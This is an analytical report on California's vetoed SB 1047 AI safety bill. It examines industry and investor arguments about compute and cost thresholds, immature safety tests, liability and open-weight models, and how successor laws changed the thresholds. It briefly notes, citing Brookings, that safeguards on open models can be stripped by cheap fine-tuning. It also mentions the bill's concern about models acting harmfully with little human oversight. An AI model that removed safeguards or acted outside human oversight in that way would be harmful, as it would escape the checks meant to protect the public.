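# Tech industry and venture capital arguments that SB 1047 would lock in bad rules

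## What SB 1047 would have required and who in the industry opposed it

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have imposed safety requirements on developers of the largest and most expensive AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced it in February. The legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, objecting, among other things, that it singled out models by size and cost.

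Much of the technology industry fought the bill. Trade associations, investors and some of the largest AI developers argued, in various ways, that California would be writing numbers, tests and liability into law before the science could support them, and that this would hurt startups and open-source developers. But the industry was divided. According to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), the AI developer Anthropic offered its support if legislators made certain amendments. The Senate Judiciary Committee (2024), in its analysis of the bill, counted "a host of tech companies" among the supporters that spring.

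### Which models the bill covered

The bill sorted models mainly by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training compute is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. People often confuse this total with FLOP per second, which measures a machine's speed.

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defined a "covered model" as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud-computing prices. It also set duties for operators of a "computing cluster", defined as a set of linked machines with a theoretical speed of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running constantly at that minimum speed would take about eleven and a half days to reach 10^26 operations.

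The bill covered only models that exceeded both the compute and cost thresholds. Wiener (2024) wrote in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* on 1 July 2024 that no publicly released model had used that much training compute. The bill therefore targeted the next generation of models. Wiener regarded this as restraint, but the California Chamber of Commerce (2024), a business association, complained to the governor about "regulating a technology that does not yet exist".

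A model could also be covered through fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on additional data, usually at a small fraction of the original cost. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3×10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model. The original developer would also have had to consider the risks of copies and lesser modifications, which the bill called "covered model derivatives".

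That last rule had the most effect on open-weight models, usually called "open source" in the 2024 letters. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and when a company publishes them, anyone can download, run and modify the model. The company then can't monitor how people use the model or cut them off, which it could do if it kept the weights on its own servers.

California's Government Operations Agency would have had to reset the compute figures through regulation by January 2027 and every year after that. The original figures would have stayed in force until it did. The $100 million floor would have changed only with inflation.

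### What a developer had to do

The duties depended on the bill's definition of "critical harm". The definition covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; harm on the same scale from a model acting with little human oversight, in ways that would be a serious enough crime if a person did them; and other grave harms of comparable severity. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

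Before training began, the developer would have had to protect the model against theft and misuse, build in a way to shut it down promptly, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol would have had to describe the tests the developer would run, how those tests accounted for later changes to the model by others, and the conditions that would trigger a shutdown. Senior staff would have been responsible for carrying it out. The developer would have had to publish a redacted copy and show the full one to the state Attorney General on request.

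Before releasing a model, the developer would have had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and keep records detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the tests. The developer would also have had to take "reasonable care" to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not have released the model or put it to ordinary use.

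Each year, the developer would also have had to review its protocol and safeguards, hire an independent auditor (from 2026) and send the Attorney General a statement of compliance signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. It would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights. The Attorney General could have enforced these requirements by civil suit.

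The bill would also have protected whistleblowers and required operators of computing clusters to check the identity and purpose of customers buying enough compute to train a covered model. It called for a public computing cluster named CalCompute. The whistleblower clauses drew surprisingly little opposition. The Markup noted that Meta, Microsoft and Google had said little about them in their long letters to lawmakers.

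### How the text changed

The bill that reached Newsom differed a good deal from the one opponents attacked in their first letters. *Bill Texts*, on the bill tracker LegiScan, lists five sets of amendments between 5 June and 22 August alone. The table shows the changes most relevant to the industry's arguments.

| Version | Models covered | Main duty | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring (March to May) | Over 10^26 operations, or expected to reach similar performance | Rule out hazardous capabilities before training and certify this under penalty of perjury, or else adopt safeguards | A new Frontier Model Division |
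| June | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million; or fine-tuned with 3×10^25 operations | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk; perjury clause remains | The Division, under a new Board of Frontier Models; it may reset the compute figures from 2027 |
| August (final) | As in June, with a $10 million floor for fine-tuning | "Reasonable care"; perjury clause gone | Attorney General; the Government Operations Agency resets the compute figures, with the Board's approval |
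| Passage, 28–29 August | | | Assembly 48–16, Senate 30–9 |
| Veto, 29 September | | | |

The final votes come from an encyclopedia entry on the act. The Senate had passed an earlier version in May by 32 to 1. The analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) is the best guide to the June text. Not all of the amendments softened the bill. The final text required audits from 2026, two years earlier than the June text. It also removed the Frontier Model Division but gave the division's power over the thresholds to the Government Operations Agency.

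Some objections were correct about one version of the bill but not the next. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z, 2024) argued on 2 August that the shutdown requirement applied to every covered model, including those the developer no longer controlled. Wiener had denied this a month earlier. The June wording supported a16z, because its definition of a full shutdown applied the limit "controlled by a developer" only to derivatives. The final text extended that limit to the covered models themselves, so the objection no longer applied.

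The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), dated 23 August, objected that SB 1047 would require cluster operators to predict whether a customer meant to "deploy" a covered model. That wording came from the spring version of the bill. By June, the bill required operators to predict whether the customer meant to train one, but the Chamber repeated the old wording to the governor in September.

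### Who opposed it

The Chamber of Progress (2024), a technology industry association, wrote to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 11 March that the bill "will limit competition and slow innovation".

The broadest coalition joined the opposition two weeks later, when the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) sent its first letter on 26 March. TechNet, another technology trade association, was among the signers. The coalition sent a second letter on 8 May, which the Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) signed and published. After the August floor alert, the coalition requested a veto on 6 September in a letter that TechNet signed again and the National Venture Capital Association joined. The coalition represented companies that build AI, companies that use it, and cloud providers that disliked the customer checks. It wanted federal bodies to set the standards, especially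 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was then drafting guidance on testing.

In June, Y Combinator, the San Francisco startup incubator, opposed the bill with a letter from founders. The Markup reported more than 130 founders as signers, while ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* reported over 140 companies. The signers objected to the bill's vague terms and to making developers liable for other people's misuse. They also argued that the compute threshold might soon mean little and that the shutdown duty was a "de facto ban on open-source AI development". *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024) reported that Luther Lowe, Y Combinator's head of public policy, called the letter the voice of "Little Tech". About half of the companies the incubator supports worked on AI, but few of them were likely to spend $100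 million on training a model. The risk to them was mostly indirect, because if large developers stopped publishing weights, startups that built on those weights would have to pay for closed models or do without.

a16z had more at stake directly. Its August letter mentions over $35 billion in committed capital and holdings in nearly 100 AI development firms, some of them open-source developers, and adds that several had raised well over $100 million to pay for training. (The bill's floor applied to the computing cost of one model, so raising that much money did not by itself bring a startup under it.) The firm had already published an open letter in June arguing that the bill would "stifle open-source AI", as Fortune (2024) reported. Two of its general partners carried the case to a wider public, Anjney Midha in an interview that month and Martin Casado in a long public campaign. The August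 letter, by the firm's chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy, is the most detailed statement of the investors' case. It answers Wiener's letter of 1 July and addresses the text as it stood before the August amendments.

Unlike the investors, Meta and Google could expect the bill's duties to apply to them directly. By a16z's count, each had already trained a model with more than 3×10^25 operations, so a model would need at most a little over three times as much computation to fall within the covered range. In a letter also sent in June, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, objected that the bill would hold developers to "standards that don't exist" and demand more of companies that release open models than they could realistically do, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Meta had an obvious interest in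 the second point because it published the weights of its Llama models, which users had downloaded more than 300 million times. Google warned lawmakers that California would become "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", in a letter that The Markup quoted in August.

### What "lock-in" means here

This report uses "lock-in" to summarize three separate objections: that the rule came too early, that it would be hard to change, and that it would forestall or shape later rules elsewhere. The opponents used other terms. The Chamber's coalition wrote "obsolete", a16z wrote "arbitrary", and Meta wrote of "standards that don't exist".

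These arguments need to be considered separately because each can hold without the others. A state gets locked into a bad rule only when the rule is both premature and rigid. The damage from a premature rule is limited if an agency can correct it every January. Rigidity also does limited damage if the legislature got the rule right at the start.

In its letter, Meta mostly argued that the bill was premature, as did the Chamber when it advised letting the federal standards bodies finish their work first. The opponents' complaints about rigidity were in tension. The Chamber predicted in March, and again in May, that the thresholds would be obsolete within a year and the law would have to change again. a16z called them "arbitrary and shifting" in a heading and complained that the Frontier Model Division would have "far too much unchecked discretion" to alter them. Addressing one complaint would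 tend to aggravate the other. Both could still be fair, since the bill left the compute figure to an agency and the dollar figure to the legislature.

The claim about later rules is the least settled of the three. The coalition warned in its spring letters that SB 1047 would "undermine sensible federal efforts", but predicted in the same letters that the bill's unclear definitions would discourage other states from copying it. If so, the likely result was a patchwork of conflicting state laws, which would burden businesses but is a different problem from a bad rule spreading across the country. The better evidence that the bill might have spread comes from Wiener, its author. He reminded a Y Combinator audience that California had passed its privacy law in 2018 after years of federal inaction, and said, "we set a standard that I think was a really powerful one."

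## The argument that fixed compute and cost thresholds would become outdated

Opponents of SB 1047 argued that training compute is a poor measure of danger. Midha (2024), in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, compared it to the steel in a car, since the amount of steel distinguishes a truck from a sedan but reveals little about what either can do. Opponents also argued that developers keep getting more out of each operation while operations get cheaper. They concluded that thresholds set in 2024 would soon apply to the wrong models, including models built by startups.

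Midha called a fixed compute figure "completely flawed". ITPro reported that Y Combinator's founders found the threshold "problematic" because "specific metrics" might quickly become arbitrary. The Chamber's coalition expected the thresholds to be "obsolete within a year". It also called the definition both too broad and too narrow, arguing that a small model can be more dangerous than a large one.

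### Which way a fixed number fails

Midha reasoned that models using far less than 10^26 operations would soon be as capable as the 10^26 models of 2024, so the threshold "would quickly expand to cover many more models". The premise is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow. If a developer learns to build an equally capable model with a third of the compute, that model is further below the threshold, so the law doesn't cover it.

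Midha's conclusion fits the spring version of the bill, which also covered any model that developers could expect to perform as well as a 10^26 model of 2024. That standard would have stayed fixed while the cost of reaching it fell every year, so the bill would have covered smaller and smaller developers. But the clause was gone from the text that went before the Assembly's privacy committee on 18 June, and a16z published Midha's interview the next day. The coalition had complained in May that the clause offered "little to no certainty" about which models it covered. The complaint was fair, but the clause was also the only part of the definition that tracked capability without needing updates.

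*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows about threefold a year and the computation a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold. At those rates, a capability that took 10^26 operations in mid-2024 would take about 1.1×10^25 two years later. A developer with perhaps $11 million to spend on computing could have been covered under the spring text, but would have been far below the thresholds in the later versions.

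The threefold figure is uncertain. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes much of the measured progress to the growing size of training runs. If that is right, developers training small models gain less than average, and models with dangerous capabilities would take longer to fall below a fixed threshold.

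SB 1047 counted only the computation used in training, but developers can also use computation afterward, for example by letting a model reason for longer or sample many answers. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a capability that needs 10^26 training operations in one design may need only 10^24 in another that makes up the difference during use.

### What cheaper chips would have done

The cost threshold made the industry's conclusion harder to support. From June, the bill covered a newly trained model only if it exceeded both the compute and cost thresholds, so falling prices would have taken models out of its scope.

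Nvidia's H100, the standard training chip of 2024, performs about 4×10^14 useful operations a second if it runs at roughly 40% of its peak speed. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours, and its cost depends on the price of renting the chips.

| Price of one chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 operations | Cost of 3×10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|
| $2.50 | $174 million | $52 million |
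| $1.44 | $100 million | $30 million |
| $1.00 | $69 million | $21 million |
| $0.48 | $33 million | $10 million |

At $2.50 an hour, a run of 10^26 operations costs more than the bill's $100 million floor. Below $1.44 an hour, the same run costs less than the floor and is no longer covered. If the price started at $2.50 in mid-2024 and computing became 1.3 times cheaper each year, the run's cost would have fallen below the floor in the second half of 2026. a16z wrote that, "given Moore's Law" (the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years), the thresholds were virtually certain to cover a large number of startups soon. But with a dollar floor, cheaper computing takes runs of a given size out of the bill's coverage.

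Growing budgets were the real reason to expect more covered models. a16z had a good argument for this that didn't depend on Moore's Law. It cited data showing that the compute used to train AI models was rising 4.1-fold a year. The largest models it named needed only two to three times more compute to reach 10^26 operations, so at that pace the first covered models were less than a year away.

### Were startups covered?

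a16z claimed that even early-stage AI startups had training costs that "routinely exceed" $100 million. Its evidence was the money they had raised, not what one model cost to train. Midha objected that nobody knew what to count: data, salaries, earlier training runs, human feedback? The June text settled much of this. It priced only the computing power, at average cloud rates, "as reasonably assessed by the developer", so data purchases and salaries were out. Whether abandoned or experimental runs counted was less clear.

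The venture capital firm a16z wrote that at least three existing models already exceeded "this threshold": Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and, probably, OpenAI's GPT-4. None of these came from a small company. a16z also used the wrong threshold, because 3×10^25 operations was the limit for fine-tuning a model that was already covered. These companies had trained their models from scratch, so the 10^26 limit applied, and none of the three reached it. Epoch AI, whose data a16z cited, later put GPT-4 at about 2.1×10^25, below even the fine-tuning limit.

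a16z also compared the bill to the export controls of the 1990s, which restricted sales of "supercomputers" slower than a modern phone. Those limits did age badly. But they concerned a machine's speed, whereas the definition of a covered model used a total. At the 15.8 trillion operations a second that a16z quoted for an iPhone 14, reaching 10^26 would take about 200,000 years. Midha's interviewer went further and claimed that a Macintosh G4 from the 1990s would have counted as a national security threat "according to this bill's parameters". That is simply wrong.

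The comparison better fit the bill's definition of a computing cluster, which did use speed. Its threshold was 10^20 operations a second, or the speed of more than six million iPhones. Only a new law could have changed that figure. It has already begun to look small, since Epoch AI describes the largest known AI data center as equivalent to roughly 700,000 H100s, or about seven times the threshold. The harm would have been modest, because the customer checks applied only when a customer used enough compute to train a covered model.

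a16z had a stronger case on fine-tuning. It correctly pointed out that the June text covered fine-tuning "regardless of training costs". In practice, though, the compute limit excluded small companies, since 3×10^25 operations would have cost about $52 million at $2.50 an hour. The firm also exaggerated in claiming that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law. A company that stayed under the fine-tuning limit did not become a "developer", and the duties stayed with whoever had trained the original model.

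Starting in 2027, a regulator could have lowered that compute limit, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had supplied a reason to do it. Its analysis noted that OpenAI's models began to change their behavior after fine-tuning on about 200,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), while leaked specifications suggested that GPT-4's original training had used 13 trillion. The committee doubted that the original developer could guarantee a model's safety against so much further training by others. A lower limit would have passed responsibility from that developer to the fine-tuner sooner, and in June the bill had no dollar threshold to protect small fine-tuners. The $10 million floor added in August excluded nobody at 2024 prices whom the compute limit didn't already exclude, but it would have protected small fine-tuners if the regulator had cut that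 limit.

The final text of SB 1047 directly covered a startup only if it spent more than $100 million on computing for one model, or more than $10 million on very large fine-tuning of a covered model. Some venture-backed companies spend that much, but most startups were exposed only indirectly, through open models.

### "Arbitrary and shifting"

a16z complained that the thresholds were both "arbitrary and shifting", a tension that no drafting could have removed. A fixed threshold becomes outdated, but if an agency can change it, a company planning a large training run in 2025 can't be sure which rules will apply in 2028.

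Wiener accepted part of the criticism, telling the investors "I can understand this concern". He defended the 10^26 figure, borrowed from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, as a filter. He argued that the state could safely leave models below it alone because developers had already tested them for highly hazardous capabilities. Developers of models above it had to find out whether their models were dangerous, but the models were not presumed to be. Wiener also pointed to the new power to update the figure.

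This is a reasonable answer to the first premise. A crude filter is acceptable if a false alarm leads only to some testing, and *Beyond Training* still described compute thresholds as a useful first screen in 2026. But SB 1047's filter triggered more than testing, including audits and exposure to lawsuits. Even if the filter was accurate for models in 2024, it might not be accurate for small models in 2027.

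a16z wrote that the bill placed "no requirements or guardrails" on changes to the thresholds, but the June text required any update to reflect technological developments, the scientific literature and widely accepted standards. The committee called the Division's discretion "considerably constrained", which seems a little generous, since an agency can find scientific literature to support quite different numbers. The main constraint was the $100 million floor, which the Division couldn't change.

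A less noticed change concerned which models the updated definition had to cover. The June version specified those posing the "greatest risk" of enabling critical harms, while the final bill, as reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), specified those posing "significant risk". "Greatest risk" suggests raising the threshold as models grow, to keep up with the frontier. "Significant risk" suggests a fixed level of danger, in which case the threshold should fall as algorithms improve. The committee had described both possibilities, that a 10^25 model might one day be able to cause a critical harm and that 10^26 models might turn out harmless in a world of 10^28 and 10^29 models.

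The agency could have changed which models the law covered by raising the compute threshold, but lowering it would have had little effect. On the assumptions used above, $100 million would buy about 1.1×10^26 operations by January 2027, when the first update was due. Lowering the threshold from 10^26 then would have covered no additional newly trained models, because any model below 10^26 would have cost less than $100 million and failed the cost test. This is a case of lock-in, but it would have left the law too weak, whereas the investors warned that it would become too strong.

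### The governor's objection

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Governor Newsom (2024) wrote that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be "equally or even more dangerous". He also complained that the bill applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, regardless of whether anyone used it in a high-risk setting.

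The industry had also made the point about small models in the coalition's letters, but that point is hard to reconcile with the rest of its case. The natural remedy is to cover more developers, including small ones, which a16z and Y Combinator strongly opposed. Newsom insisted that any framework must "keep pace with the technology itself" but didn't mention that the bill provided for annual updates. He could have made a stronger objection than the one in his veto message by arguing that the dollar floor made those updates nearly useless against small models.

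### How many models crossed the line

The prediction that the thresholds would be obsolete within a year was wrong. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* listed no model above 10^26 operations in October 2024. The first was Grok-3, from Elon Musk's xAI, in February 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). By mid-2025 Epoch AI had added one more, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, with an estimate of 1.5×10^26 operations that it labeled speculative.

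xAI makes the startup question less tidy. It was founded only in 2023, so a young company was the first to cross the line. But Epoch put Grok-3 at 4.6×10^26 operations, which would cost about $800 million at $2.50 a chip-hour. A company that can pay for that can also pay for an auditor.

More of the investors' fears would have come true under a lower threshold. The European Union's AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations pose systemic risk. Epoch found 33 publicly disclosed models at or above that level by mid-2025, including models from the French startup Mistral and the small American company Inflection.

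Epoch projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. It warned that regulators would have to cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold. These projections don't account for SB 1047's cost threshold, which would have excluded some of the cheaper runs later in the decade. They are also hard to check because developers disclose little about training compute. Epoch often infers it from benchmark scores, a method that was off by an average factor of 2.2 in Epoch's tests.

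The largest training runs have grown more slowly than the trend suggested. As of September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, at about 5×10^26 operations, as the largest known. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* partly explains why. OpenAI used less compute for the initial training of GPT-5 than for that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because improving a model afterwards had become a cheaper way to get results. Epoch's low-precision estimate for GPT-4.5 was only 6.4×10^25 operations. If that was about right, SB 1047's coverage of OpenAI's main model of 2025 would have depended on how much compute the company spent on later training and whether that compute counted toward the bill's threshold.

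That episode supports Midha's first premise better than anything in the interview. It also makes the regulator's task look difficult, because there are conflicting reasons to change a single threshold. Epoch's projections are a reason to raise it, so that the number of covered models stays manageable, while *The Closing Window* argues for lowering it once developers can train catastrophically dangerous models with less compute.

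The $100 million threshold has also become outdated, at least as a way to identify the largest AI companies. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The 2026 figure is roughly $100 million a day, although it includes computing for serving customers as well as for training.

### The thresholds lawmakers chose next

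A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's narrower successor to SB 1047. It kept the 10^26 figure but, according to the analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), dropped the minimum training cost. Anyone who trains a general-purpose model above 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer", with relatively light duties. Heavier duties apply to a "large frontier developer", whose annual revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeds $500 million. An earlier draft set the revenue threshold at $100 million.

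SB 53's revenue test protects startups much more directly than a cost test. A company that has raised a billion dollars and sold almost nothing can train an enormous model and still avoid the law's heavier duties. But revenue has even less to do with danger than compute does, and the law still doesn't cover small dangerous models, the subject of Newsom's main complaint. Dropping the cost floor also makes a16z's argument about Moore's Law relevant again. As chips get cheaper, more small companies will be able to afford 10^26 operations, and SB 53 will cover them, though only in its lighter tier.

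SB 53 weakened the power to update the thresholds. A draft of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. Legislators removed that power, one of several changes that the committee said were meant to address opponents' concerns. Under the final law, the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from January 2027 and recommend changes to the legislature, which can ignore them. This addressed "shifting," one of the two complaints in a16z's heading, but left California with a compute threshold that is harder to change than the one in SB 1047.

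New York made a similar change. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a computing cost above $100 million, much as SB 1047 had. It also covered some cheaper models made by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. This addressed one way a capable model can fall below a compute threshold. The amended law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, the same figure as in California's law.

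## The argument that liability would rest on safety standards that did not exist

Another objection to SB 1047's testing and safeguard duties was that nobody yet knew which tests or precautions were adequate. The Washington Examiner reported that Meta told Wiener that there were "no existing benchmarks" for the safety testing the bill called for, and that industry and governments were still working out which ones to use. If so, a court or a state official would have had to decide what was adequate based on poor evidence, and that early decision might have lasted. Developers who couldn't tell in advance whether they had done enough would have held models back, especially open-weight models, which nobody can recall after release.

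The premise had support outside the industry. On 7 August, Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to Wiener that the standards, benchmarks and evaluations behind the bill were "significantly underdeveloped" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Twelve days later Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), both California members of Congress, praised the latest amendments but maintained the objection. a16z pointed out that the lack of standard metrics would be as much of a problem for auditors as for developers.

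Lofgren also wrote that the bill "requires firms to adhere to voluntary guidance" that did not yet exist, but this was out of date. The spring text had required developers to implement all "covered guidance", including industry best practices. In May, the Chamber's coalition fairly complained, in the letter that SIIA published, that nobody could say what those practices were. From June, the bill only required developers to "consider" such guidance. *Lies and deception*, an article by the journalist Garrison Lovely and a co-author who favored the bill, quoted Sunny Gandhi, one of the bill's sponsors, who called a later version of the claim "incorrect on two counts" because some guidance did exist and the bill did not require anyone to follow it.

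### Certifying a model before training it

The earliest version of the argument concerned timing. The bill's spring text let a developer escape most duties by certifying, before training, that a model would have no hazardous capabilities. Chamber of Progress called this "effectively impossible" because nobody can know what a model will be able to do before it exists. The California Chamber of Commerce said a developer had to train a model to test it but could not train it until it had passed. That was an exaggeration, because a developer that couldn't certify its model could still train it under the bill's safeguards. But the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also found the timing confusing, and in June it removed the exemption.

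Part of the problem remained in the June text, which required a developer to write down, before training, "specific tests and test results that would be sufficient" to show that the model was acceptably safe. In a letter of 23 July to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Anthropic (2024) objected that training can take months and that a company can't list every test in reproducible detail beforehand. The final text required a "testing procedure" that took reasonable care to evaluate the risk, so the developer would no longer have had to name the passing result in advance.

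### From "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care"

The June text required a safety protocol that provided "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk. a16z complained that the bill explained only that this phrase did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty". This was a fair criticism of the drafting, and much more careful than the firm's public claim, quoted in *Lies and deception*, that developers would have to "prove that their models can't possibly be used" for the listed harms.

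In August 2024, the bill's "reasonable assurance" standard was replaced with "reasonable care," the ordinary standard of negligence law, which requires the care a sensible person would take in the same position. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) judged that the change probably meant less rigor about safety but more legal certainty, since courts have applied the care standard for hundreds of years.

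The difference matters a great deal if good tests don't exist. Suppose a developer runs every known test and finds nothing alarming, but the tests are too crude to support much confidence. It may well have taken reasonable care, but it would have more trouble showing reasonable assurance, which depends on what the tests can establish. Meta's objection was therefore stronger against the June text it addressed than against the version Newsom received.

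The California Legislature also listed what a court should weigh when judging a developer's care: how good its protocol was, how faithfully it followed that protocol, how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously it had investigated the risks. The comparison with other developers is the best reply to the lock-in argument. A court judging a 2028 release would look at what other companies were doing in 2028, so the poor tests of 2024 would not have become the permanent standard.

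I would not push this reply too far, and neither should the bill's defenders.

The four factors were "relevant but not conclusive", so a developer could satisfy all of them and still be held liable. The final text also kept a ban on releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk", whatever care the developer had taken. Auditors would have had to follow regulations from the Government Operations Agency, which would have let officials lock in methods early. Daniel Jeffries, the head of an AI startup, was objecting to this kind of power when he told Fortune that nobody wanted "a small unelected board implementing vague safety standards on a whim".

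### Casado's marginal-risk test

Some opponents wanted a better understanding of AI's risks as well as better tests. In *a16z partner Martin Casado*, a commentary Fortune ran after the veto, Casado (2024) argued that lawmakers should leave the existing rules alone until researchers understood AI's "marginal risk", meaning the new kinds of risk it adds to those of existing computer systems. He recalled that many people had thought OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, and that far more powerful models had since been in use for years with little effect on security threats.

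The bill already applied a version of this marginal-risk test to individual harms. It excluded harm from publicly available information and harm from a combination of software if the model had made no material contribution. Casado wanted the test applied earlier, to the decision whether to legislate at all. But measuring marginal risk requires the same evaluations that opponents called immature, and Casado's approach obliges nobody to carry them out. GPT-2 is also weak evidence about models trained with vastly more computation. In its 2025 analysis of SB 53, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared if capabilities jumped.

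### Anthropic's alternative

Wiener answered the complaint about missing tests by pointing out that the large developers had already promised the White House they would run them. That promise was awkward for any company that then told legislators the tests did not exist. But a legal duty to test sufficiently is harder to meet than a promise to test.

Anthropic's experience supported both sides. It had applied its own safety policy to two product launches and found this a reasonable burden for a company able to train a covered model. But its leaders had spent months drafting that policy, and the first launch still revealed "many ambiguities". The company concluded that the state could easily be wrong about what prevents catastrophes, and that overly prescriptive rules risked "locking the industry in" to poor practices.

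Anthropic proposed that the law require each large developer to publish a safety plan but let the developer decide its contents. Before any harm occurred, the state would mostly enforce honesty about the plan. If a defect in the plan contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic argued that a developer can train a model to refuse a terrorist's requests, whereas a laptop maker can't stop a terrorist from using its product.

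Legislators adopted many of these proposals. They removed the Frontier Model Division and the perjury clause, and made the quality of a developer's plan a factor in whether the developer had taken reasonable care. They kept the audits, the cloud customer checks and the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which Anthropic had wanted to extend to 15 days.

The proposal deals well with immature standards because companies could change their methods without asking anyone. Its weakness is that it relies on deterrence. The threat of a larger judgment does little more to deter a company that already expects a catastrophe to bankrupt it, and compensation cannot help the people killed. According to Brookings, the resulting amendment on enforcement "significantly decreases the protective power" of the bill.

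### What liability the bill added

Wiener told the investors that developers could already be sued if their models contributed to harm. The California Senate Judiciary Committee cited the state's general rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause by failing to use ordinary care. a16z replied that software contracts usually block negligence claims for purely financial losses. But such contracts mainly protect a developer against claims from its customers. The victims of an attack on a power grid would have no contract with the developer, and many of their losses would not be purely financial.

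a16z was nevertheless right that the bill created new liability. Ordinary negligence law does not require a company to write a protocol or hire an auditor, and it does not let the Attorney General seek a fine based on the cost of a model. Wiener was wrong to write that the state could sue only if "a catastrophe then occurs". Under the June text, a court could order a shutdown or deletion only in response to harm or an imminent threat, but the committee's summary attached no such condition to fines.

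Those fines could reach 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labor, for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model that cost $100 million, the maximums were $10 million and $30 million. The final text based the percentages on computing costs alone and limited the fines to violations that caused harm or posed an imminent risk to public safety.

The wording of SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General sue in more cases than Brookings thought. Brookings read it as allowing a suit only after a critical harm had happened or become imminent, but a violation that injured one person could have led to a fine, and the text listed injunctions separately, without requiring any harm. It also allowed damages, including punitive damages, with no cap tied to the cost of the model. After a disaster that caused $500 million in harm, those damages would have worried a developer more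 than a $10 million fine.

### Could developers have gone to jail?

Y Combinator falsely claimed in its letter that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". The June text required a senior officer to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, but perjury means knowingly stating something untrue. Wiener replied that "incorrect predictions about a model's performance are not perjury". Brookings agreed, adding that prosecutors rarely bring perjury charges and even more rarely win them, though some critics feared that an ambitious prosecutor might abuse the clause.

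a16z had a better point about the certificates themselves. It conceded that Wiener was "generally correct" about the law, but predicted that lawyers would tell officers to list every imaginable risk, which would make the documents less informative. That seems likely, and removing the perjury clause in August would only partly have cured it, because officers still had to sign a statement about the harms their models might cause.

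### A stranger modifies an open model

The hardest case for the bill involved open weights. Suppose a company spends $200 million on computing to train a covered model and publishes the weights. A stranger fine-tunes a copy to remove its safeguards, then uses its precise instructions to attack a power grid, causing $600 million of damage. Brookings reported that a determined person could strip the safeguards from the leading open models of 2024 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50.

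| Question | June text | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Did the stranger have a developer's duties? | No | No |
| Was the modified copy a "derivative"? | Yes | Apparently not |
| What did the company owe? | Reasonable assurance against unreasonable risk, including from derivatives | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm, including from derivatives |
| Did it have to be able to shut down the modified copy? | No, because it didn't control the copy | No, for the same reason |
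| Maximum fine for a first violation | 10% of development cost, so at least $20 million | 10% of computing cost, or $20 million |

Criminal law and ordinary negligence law would still have applied to the stranger, but the bill's own duties would not have. The venture capital firm a16z wrongly claimed that those duties would apply to anyone who modified a covered model. It was right that some kinds of derivative had no minimum size or cost, but that only made the original developer responsible for more copies.

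The second row reflects what looks like a drafting mistake. Wiener presented the $10 million fine-tuning threshold as a response to the open-source community, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank. Legislators put that figure into the definitions of both a covered model and a derivative. Read literally, the final text did not count a copy that someone had fine-tuned for $2.50 as a derivative. This would probably not have protected the company, which still had to assess the risks of later modifications and take care that its original model did not "materially enable" a critical harm.

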